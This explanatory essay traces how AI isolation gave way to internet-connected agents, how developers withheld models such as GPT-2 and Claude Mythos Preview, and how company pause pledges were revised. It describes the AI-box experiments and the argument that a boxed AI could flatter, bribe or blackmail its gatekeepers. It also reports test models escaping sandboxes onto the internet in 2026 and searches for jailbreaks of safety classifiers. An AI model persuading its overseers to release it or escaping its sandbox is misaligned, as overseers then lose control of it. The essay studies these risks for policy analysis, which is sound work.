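# What the End of AI Isolation Implies for Proposals to Restrict AI

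## What AI isolation was and how it was given up

Isolation, or boxing, means cutting an AI system off from the internet and other outside systems, so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel that people watch. A simple case is a model on a computer with no network connection, whose answers one operator reads on a screen. From the early 2000s, writers on the risks of advanced AI discussed isolation as an obvious precaution and argued over whether it would work. Between 2021 and 2026, the companies that built the technology instead connected their models to the web, to other firms' software, to the mouse and keyboard of ordinary computers, and finally to users' bank accounts and payment cards.

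That history raises doubts about every other proposal to restrict AI. Some people want laws permitting only AI that answers questions or gives advice. Others want a limit on how capable AI may become, or a halt to development. If developers gave up isolation so easily, it is fair to ask why any of these restrictions would fare better.

Four terms help distinguish the proposals. An *oracle AI* is a system designed only to answer questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. *Tool AI* computes or advises on request but does not pursue goals by acting on its own, like a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. An *agent* carries out a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions, usually with software tools. For example, a program that is told to book a trip, then searches for flights, compares them and pays for one, is an agent. A *scaffold*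 is ordinary software that feeds a model's outputs back to it and connects it to tools. BabyAGI, a small program from 2023, was a scaffold that could turn a question-answering model into an agent without changing the model.

A *capability cap* is a rule against building or releasing AI above a set level of ability. Because ability is hard to measure in advance, drafters often use computing power as a stand-in. For example, a law might forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A *pause* is a temporary halt, by one developer or by many together, to the development of more capable frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The best-known request for a pause is an open letter from spring 2023 with more than 30,000 signatures. TIME, correcting its own account of the letter, noted that the signatories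 wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but did not ask for a stop to all development.

### The box and its weakness

One early version of the debate appears on a 2002 web page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which opens with an imagined exchange. One speaker suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that an AI smarter than any human would persuade someone to let it out.

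Yudkowsky tested the reply by role-play, with himself as the AI and a volunteer as the gatekeeper, typing to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. He would pay a gatekeeper who kept the AI contained $10 in the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, and $20 in the second, against David McFadzean that July. Both gatekeepers let him out. Under the rules he wrote down afterwards, the AI player may not offer real-world bribes or win by a verbal trick, and the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or for none. Nobody outside the games knows what he said. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that readers of a transcript would only tell themselves that they would have resisted. Two secret games between humans are weak evidence about machines, and Yudkowsky called the results strictly anecdotal.

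A decade later Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the oracle, which they defined as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. Even if nothing but answers could leave the box, a sufficiently skilled oracle could use them to flatter, bribe or blackmail the people who consult it, or to give advice whose distant effects lead to its release.

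Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) grouped boxing with other methods of "capability control", which limit what an AI can do without changing its goals. Katja Grace's reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* (2014) also lists stunting, which restricts the AI's abilities or information, and tripwires, which test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. A companion summary, Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), describes how Bostrom sorted advanced AI into four "castes". Besides oracles and tools, there are genies, which carry out one high-level command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on their own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom held that each caste could more or less imitate the others, so they differ in how people control them but hardly in what they could ultimately do. For example, a person who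 asks an oracle for a plan and then follows it has something close to a genie.

The known weakness of isolation is that a system useful enough to consult already affects the world. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* makes this argument on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Burying the computers under a dozen meters of concrete would make an AI safe but useless. If developers instead let the AI talk to one person, Alice, in the hope that it will hand over some technology no human could invent, she will have to do many things she does not understand and will become the AI's arms and legs.

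This argument is weaker the more easily Alice can check the answers. It has little force if she asks for a summary of a document that she can read herself. The argument was about superintelligence, and the models that companies first connected to the internet were far from superintelligent.

Grace raises a different problem, which is competition. While one developer keeps its AI boxed, a less careful one can build an unboxed AI that overtakes it. Grace wrote that capability control is in this respect like slowing down AI research, "helpful in the short term while we find better solutions". She also allowed that this may be too gloomy, since a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a free one, or might help people reach a more stable position. Isolation was thus already being compared to a pause in 2014, and the same doubt was raised about both.

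### From web search to users' wallets

Researchers took the first steps. In December 2021, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of the language model GPT-3 that looked up answers on the live web. At each step the model received a written summary of the page in view and issued one command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the model's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

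The WebGPT team considered isolation and left part of it in place. The model could not fill in forms, because it might have edited Wikipedia and then cited its own edit as a source. The researchers judged the danger very low because the model could only run searches and follow existing links, and its abilities were far below what an escape would take. They also offered a non-binding opinion that the burden of proving that web access is safe, even during training, should grow as models become more capable.

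Commercial products followed. On March 23, 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins for its chatbot ChatGPT, at first for a small set of users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced a web browser, a tool for running code, and connections to outside services including Expedia, Instacart and Slack. OpenAI said users had been asking for such features since the chatbot's launch. It also acknowledged "significant new risks". Its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. OpenAI kept some of the old caution. The browser could fetch pages but could not submit forms, and the model's code ran on a machine with no internet access. OpenAI accepted that the lack of internet access made the code tool less useful, but called it the right tradeoff to begin with.

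Developers outside OpenAI also connected its models to other software on their own. On March 30, a week after OpenAI announced the plugins, the Edinburgh developer Toran Bruce Richards posted a program called Auto-GPT. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle investor, released BabyAGI. Kahn (2023) explained how such scaffolds worked in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* The software sent GPT-4 prompts in a continuous loop, stored earlier results in a database, and connected the model to other programs. Nakajima's first version did not carry out the steps it produced, but other developers soon published versions that acted on the internet. Nakajima was new to publishing code and was surprised that other developers were running his. Users needed only an account with OpenAI, which charged for each call to the model. OpenAI could cut off a user by closing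 the account, but a company cannot do this once it has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

About a week after the plugins appeared, OpenAI's rival Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, a service that links more than 5,000 apps. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* observed that such connections directly contradicted the proposal to keep advanced AI in a box, and said OpenAI's launch had probably put pressure on Anthropic. The timing fits that explanation, but the launches could also have come a week apart because both companies were already building for the same customers.

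The next large step removed the need for special connections. On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a skill called computer use. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* records that, with suitable software, the model could follow a user's commands by moving a cursor, clicking and typing on a virtual keyboard. A plugin works only with a service that somebody has prepared for it, whereas a model that can work a screen can in principle use any program that a person can. Anthropic defended the release on safety grounds, arguing that later models might be dangerous enough to need much stronger protections, so it was better to deal with the problems of computer use early, on a weaker model, than to introduce the skill when the stakes were high. A supporter of the box would take the same worry as a reason to withhold the skill.

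By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was connecting its AI to people's finances. According to its release notes (2026), on October 2 it gave free users in the United States access to a feature that links ChatGPT to their financial accounts. In November it began giving its personal agents, which it calls dots, a wallet for paying at online checkouts, starting with some American subscribers. The agents were still isolated from the card number, because the wallet supplies a substitute payment credential so that, according to OpenAI, neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

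### What kind of restriction isolation was

No law, treaty or signed company commitment appears to have required developers to keep their products offline. The loudest critics of the change did not cite one. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for a pause, accused the industry of breaking four rules for powerful AI: do not teach it to code, do not connect it to the internet, do not give outside programmers access to it, and do not start an arms race. He presented these as a summary of past conventional wisdom. The Center for AI Safety likewise described keeping AI isolated as a prominent proposal.

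Anthropic already had its own written policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, when it released computer use. In it, the company publicly commits not to train or deploy a model without measures that keep the risks acceptable, and the required measures grow stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic calls this principle proportional protection. It assessed computer use under the policy, found that the model still belonged at the second of its safety levels, and went ahead with the release. A policy like this treats connecting a model to the outside world as one risk among others, and forbids it only if the safeguards are inadequate.

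A *binding restriction* is a limit that a law or treaty sets and backs with a penalty, while *voluntary restraint* is a limit that an actor sets for itself and can choose to lift. The isolation of AI products was at most voluntary restraint, and much of it was probably not even that. When OpenAI announced plugins, it described a model that could only emit text as "limited" and presented plugins as the remedy. The early chatbot was offline at least partly because its makers had not yet built a way to connect it. Smaller choices did reflect deliberate restraint, such as giving the model a browser that could not submit forms.

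The restraint was correspondingly easy to lift. A developer could do it with a product decision, without a regulator's approval or a competitor's consent. Once a company sold access to its model through a programming interface, any customer who could write or copy a scaffold could lift it too.

Isolation during testing is a separate practice from the isolation of deployed products, and it continues. Developers run models under training or evaluation in sandboxes, closed-off virtual computers that restrict what the model's code can reach. In July 2026 this isolation failed at OpenAI, when models under test got onto the internet and into other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the response, which includes more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI was therefore tightening its test environments in the same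 months that it was connecting its products to users' bank accounts. The incentives differ because customers pay for connected products, while weak isolation in testing brings in no revenue. Withholding a whole model, as OpenAI did for a time with GPT-2 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, is a different measure from isolating one.

### The inference from isolation to other restrictions

The pessimistic argument about other restrictions can be stated in four lines:

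1. Isolation was a restriction on AI.
2. Commercial incentives defeated it.
3. Question-answering-only designs, laws that permit only tool AI, capability caps and pauses face the same incentives.
4. Therefore they will fail too.

The first premise is only loosely true, since no one had promised or enforced much of the isolation. User demand and the speed with which rivals followed one another support the second well, although Anthropic's case for early exposure suggests that profit was not the only motive. Testimony from inside the industry supports the third. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition blaming "intense competitive pressure" for the inability of any laboratory to slow down alone, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Tegmark had written much the same in 2023. But the petitioners also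 asked for an international framework to slow everyone at once, so they evidently do not accept the fourth line. Writers on AI policy have drawn opposite conclusions from the same history.

The step from the third line to the fourth could fail for several reasons. One is that the decision would no longer belong to the companies. Each company decided for itself whether to keep its AI isolated, whereas a statute would give that decision to a legislature and penalize violations. Companies would still face commercial pressure, but they could act on it only through lobbying or evasion.

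Another difference is that far fewer actors can break a cap on training than can break a rule against scaffolds. In 2023 anyone with a paid account and some borrowed scaffold code could turn GPT-4 into an agent, whereas training a new frontier model takes a great deal of money and very large numbers of specialized chips.

Restrictions also differ in what outsiders can observe. A big data center is much harder to hide than a scaffold on a private computer, and if the scaffold uses an open-weight model, even the model's developer may not know it exists. Any rule against agents would therefore need a way for outsiders to check whether people are following it, which might be easier for a rule about large training runs.

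Proposals also differ in how much companies would have to give up to comply. In notes from 2014, Grace warned that close human oversight could leave AI systems unable to compete with more autonomous ones, even if the disadvantage was small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe. The newer proposals may do worse than isolation here, because isolation would have made a company give up its plugins and agents, while a long pause would make it give up its next model.

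## Models and features that developers held back

Developers have also withheld whole models, or single abilities, from the public because they feared misuse. These decisions are easier to study than the end of isolation because the company usually announced each one on a known date and gave a reason, so researchers can work out how long the restraint lasted and what ended it. The fullest records are for OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, seven years apart.

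### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage with coherent paragraphs. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, about 8% of that size, and withheld the training code and data. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it did so because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse automatically.

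OpenAI did not present withholding the model as a permanent ban, and its announcement conceded that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model. It wanted to keep the number of groups who might do so small at first and give the field time to discuss the matter, and it promised to say more in six months. The decision was also partly symbolic. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who thought researchers had to start changing their publication habits early, even if it looked like a joke, or they would not be ready when it mattered.

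OpenAI then released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, other groups were catching up. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model specialized in fake news articles, which had taken them about two months. They kept the largest version off the public internet but sent it to researchers who asked by email. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 in about 200 hours of work, using computers that Google lent him for free, and that he planned to publish it.

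OpenAI's policy staff called Leahy but did not quite persuade him to withhold his model. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, then argued that GPT-2 would do little damage, but that the field needed a habit of caution before dangerous systems arrived. Leahy changed his mind and kept his model private. It later proved much weaker than he had thought, so the world lost little. Still, he had followed a norm that carried no penalty, though he had no obligation to OpenAI.

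Others soon broke the norm. In August two master's students at Brown University put a full-size model online for anyone to download. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues stressed that the students had no earlier experience with language models, and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They also argued that releasing the model would help defenders, because large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer.

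Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something comparable to the full model.

OpenAI and its partners used the time to study GPT-2. In its August 2019 review, OpenAI reported that more than five groups had told it they had replicated the model. It also described a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. By November, OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019),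 OpenAI also monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that any of them were writing the code for it.

That absence of misuse may mean that the delay helped, or that the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, since a near-equivalent had been free to download for more than two months by the time OpenAI released its own model. However, Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

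Opinion at the time was divided. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that OpenAI's delay had achieved much, because the model was so easy to copy, but thought it might set a useful precedent. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. For several years afterward, companies mostly tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts.

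### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an attacker break in. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security. According to The Decoder, in a test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and the new one did so 181 times.

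Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said from the outset that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous uses.

The restriction on the general public lasted 63 days. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organizations to the project and forecast that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. It also said that Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and called the new safeguards robust enough. Outsiders cannot tell whether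 Anthropic did the decisive work on the safeguards that week or accepted weaker ones than it had wanted.

The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen user requests. If a request concerns hacking, most of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training on its answers, a weaker model responds instead. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that switches off all the safeguards, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial.

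So the public got the model without the ability that had alarmed Anthropic. Only the partners got Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic has gradually widened access, apart from an interruption in June, when a US government directive forced it to suspend both versions. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. Anthropic was still restricting the dangerous ability half a year after the first announcement, though much less tightly.

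### What defenders did with the time

The clearest result is in Firefox. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with an earlier model, according to Anthropic's May 22 progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing*. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), a post by the volunteer who maintains the code-analysis program radare2, says that Mozilla's AI-assisted work began in February and involved more than 100 of its developers, and that the fixes were released on April 21. Much of the repair therefore happened before the public had heard of the model, so not all of it was due to the announced restriction.

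Together, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without telling anyone, so the number of flaws the partners have fixed is unknown.

Repairs are easier to track in open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces figures showing that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97, or about 6%. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) reported totals of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 patched, or about 12%. Most of these repairs probably came after the June release.

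Anthropic explained the low number in May partly by timing, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and partly by a shortage of people. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that the company was asking for trust instead of publishing details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

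In November, the security company VulnCheck published a harsher count. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. KIberblick traced the gap between 217 and 629 to different definitions of a fix. The 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 include only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The 37,966 findings are also a poor base for a repair rate, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of them to anyone. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its tone.

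*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) makes another criticism that is harder to dismiss, which is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The quality of the reports also varied by project. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The maintainer pancake received 372 reports in one email in October and found no false alarms among them. He maintains more than a million lines of code as a hobby, mostly alone, and his policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours.

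The restriction led to repairs, and it helped most where paid engineers were available to make them. Volunteers needed more than two months.

### Voices, faces and images

Some restraints have lasted longer than either of these. In mid-2024 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E 2, which can imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. Tarantola reported in *The new AI tool that was deemed 'too dangerous' to release* that Microsoft had no plans to put it into a product or release it to the public, because people might use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. In June 2023 Meta had likewise kept the model and code for its speech generator Voicebox private. In March 2024 OpenAI showed Voice Engine, which needs a 15-second sample, and limited it to a small group of partners. A year later OpenAI had still not opened it to everyone.

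In these three cases, the companies held back voice cloning even though other firms, such as ElevenLabs, already offered it. This counts against the idea that a company always gives way once a rival sells the same thing. Voice cloning was probably marginal to their business, while a fraud scandal would have been expensive. The availability of other tools makes the companies' restraint impressive, but it also kept the public benefit modest because, as Tarantola noted, scammers were already using those tools to imitate the voices of their victims' relatives.

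Restrictions on image generators ended sooner. When OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to a first group of users in April 2022, it barred them from uploading real people's faces for editing. It lifted the ban that September, citing better safeguards. By then a competing generator, Stable Diffusion, was free to download. Its developer, Stability AI, had planned to offer access through its own servers before releasing the weights (the model's trained parameters), but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

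Companies have also been cautious about facial recognition. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 could interpret pictures, but held the feature back from most users until September, partly because it feared they would use it to identify strangers. It then released the feature and trained the model to refuse such requests. Search sites such as PimEyes already let anyone search for a face online.

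In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon banned police from using its facial recognition service for one year. It hoped that Congress would pass rules in that time. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely. Police could still buy facial recognition from other suppliers, including Clearview AI.

### How the restraints ended

The table sets the cases side by side. "Open-ended" describes the terms that the company announced.

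| What the developer held back | Since | What happened | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | February 2019 | Students published an equivalent; OpenAI then released its own | 6 months until the equivalent, 9 until release |
| Largest Grover model | May 2019 | Its makers released it, citing other large models already public | About 4 months |
| Police use of Amazon's facial recognition | June 2020 | Amazon extended its one-year ban indefinitely | Open-ended |
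| Editing of real faces in DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | OpenAI added safeguards | 5 months |
| Stable Diffusion's weights | 2022 | The weights leaked | 12 days |
| Picture input for GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI released it, with refusals to identify people | 6 months |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Meta kept model and code private | Open-ended |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | OpenAI kept it to selected partners | At least a year |
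| VALL-E 2 | Mid-2024 | Microsoft kept it for research | Open-ended |
| Mythos-class models | April 2026 | Anthropic added safeguards | 2 months |
| Hacking ability of those models | April 2026 | Anthropic admits vetted users only | At least 6 months |

Developers who ended a restraint by adding safeguards usually kept withholding the capability that had caused concern. Hacking requests to Fable 5 are routed to a weaker model, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse to name strangers. When a restraint ended in other ways, no restriction remained, because nobody can recall published weights and the original developer then has little reason to keep its own copy private. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate the model.

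A restriction that ends may still have succeeded if its purpose was to gain time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the GPT-2 delay as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Anthropic likewise said at the start that its restriction would end. Neither ending should count as a broken promise, and a fairer test is whether anyone was safer when the delay ended than when it began. The repaired flaws in Firefox meet that test. The studies of GPT-2 meet it less clearly, since they produced knowledge about fake text but no reliable way to detect it.

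The blog post *Staged release* argues that there is little need to release a model slowly if it is only a small advance on what people can already use, but that the case for doing so becomes stronger once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible. By this standard, there is a strong case for delaying a model that finds flaws human reviewers missed for decades, and a weak one for delaying a voice cloner that resembles products already on sale.

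The table is biased because it contains only what companies chose to announce. If a developer quietly shelves a dangerous model, no one outside the company can date the decision or learn whether it held. The groups that told OpenAI in 2019 that they had replicated GPT-2 are a partial example. OpenAI did not name them all, and said such conversations were difficult because they involved proprietary systems. Successful restraint is the kind most likely to go unnoticed, so the table probably understates how often restraint lasts. But it also omits limits that companies quietly adopted and later quietly dropped. Announced cases may also be unusual because calling a model too dangerous to release attracts publicity, and customers who hear about a new ability will soon ask the company for it.

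## Company promises to stop development

Some developers have gone further than withholding finished models and promised to stop building more capable ones if they could not make those models safe. The best-documented promise is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company published in September 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise.

### The promise of 2023

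In the first version, Anthropic (2023) announced "a public commitment to a concrete framework for managing these risks". The risks were catastrophes that an AI model would directly cause and that would not happen without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, and if a model passed a set threshold, the company had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. For example, Anthropic would have to move from level 2 to level 3 if a model could help people make biological weapons. Level 3 came to include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

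Anthropic had to wait if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called "our commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

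The policy had real effects. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to build better classifiers. Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at a cost it considered reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks.

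But the promise to pause had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it changed between versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its own limits only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. From then on, the promise depended on what rivals did, but this condition was in a footnote, and many readers thought Anthropic had committed to pause regardless.

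Anthropic loosened other terms as well. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May, the month it activated level 3, it stopped requiring that level's security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing models, arguing that so few employees could do so that they hardly affected the risk. Anthropic also added thresholds for models that can do AI research, so not every revision weakened the policy.

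### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping the level 3 protections against biological and chemical weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers. Anthropic wrote that it would promote the industry recommendations, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

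Some narrower promises to delay remain in an appendix. They apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. The policy requires no delay in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

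In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. If the explanation depends heavily on the danger that other companies' AI already poses, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. A separate roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

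Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time a long laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged that RAND's highest security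 standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, could not currently be met.

The change also came as Anthropic was nearing one of the thresholds. On February 10, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model had crossed this threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it openly said that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. But it gave up the promise because of a burden it expected and had not yet faced.

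### The argument over the revision

Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and it might have prompted governments to act. Governments would not react the same way to a report in which the company admitted high risk and still defended a release. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They argued that if only collective rules can work, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

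They became more favorable after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, but it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They preferred an open admission to either, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

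The old policy also gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive obligations or even a pause. Under version 3.0, it can admit a danger with milder consequences for itself. But outsiders can no longer check compliance simply by seeing whether Anthropic stopped. The company now sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress, and it must get outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances.

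### Promises by other companies

Companies have an uneven record even with much less demanding promises. Sixteen companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated in 2023, on matters such as testing and security. None of the commitments required them to stop development. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored each company against a detailed rubric, using only its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it, so the study measures whether outsiders can confirm that a company kept its commitments, and may understate how often companies kept them.

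In 2025, Meta and OpenAI made promises similar to Anthropic's. Meta said it would stop development if one of its frontier models reached a "critical" level of risk that it could not mitigate. OpenAI said that if its AI reached a critical level of capability, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place.

On August 10, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and asked them to honor these pledges. Sanders (2026) said that AI had reached a critical threshold, citing OpenAI's loss of control over a model in July, similar reports from Anthropic and Meta, and the first use of AI to create new viruses. He warned that senators would act if the companies did not.

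Sanders's letter was only partly right about what the companies were committed to doing. It quoted a 2023 promise that Anthropic had withdrawn six months before the letter. Meta's pledge applied only if Meta itself concluded that it could not mitigate the risk. Sanders's case was strongest against OpenAI, because three days before his letter, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

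### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. After its test models got onto the internet in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) of the latest models it planned to release.

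The news about Astra led to further limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its capability thresholds, required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had made such a commitment over hacking before. On August 18, much of the work on Astra was still paused, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, but some training of Astra continued in environments that met the new security rules.

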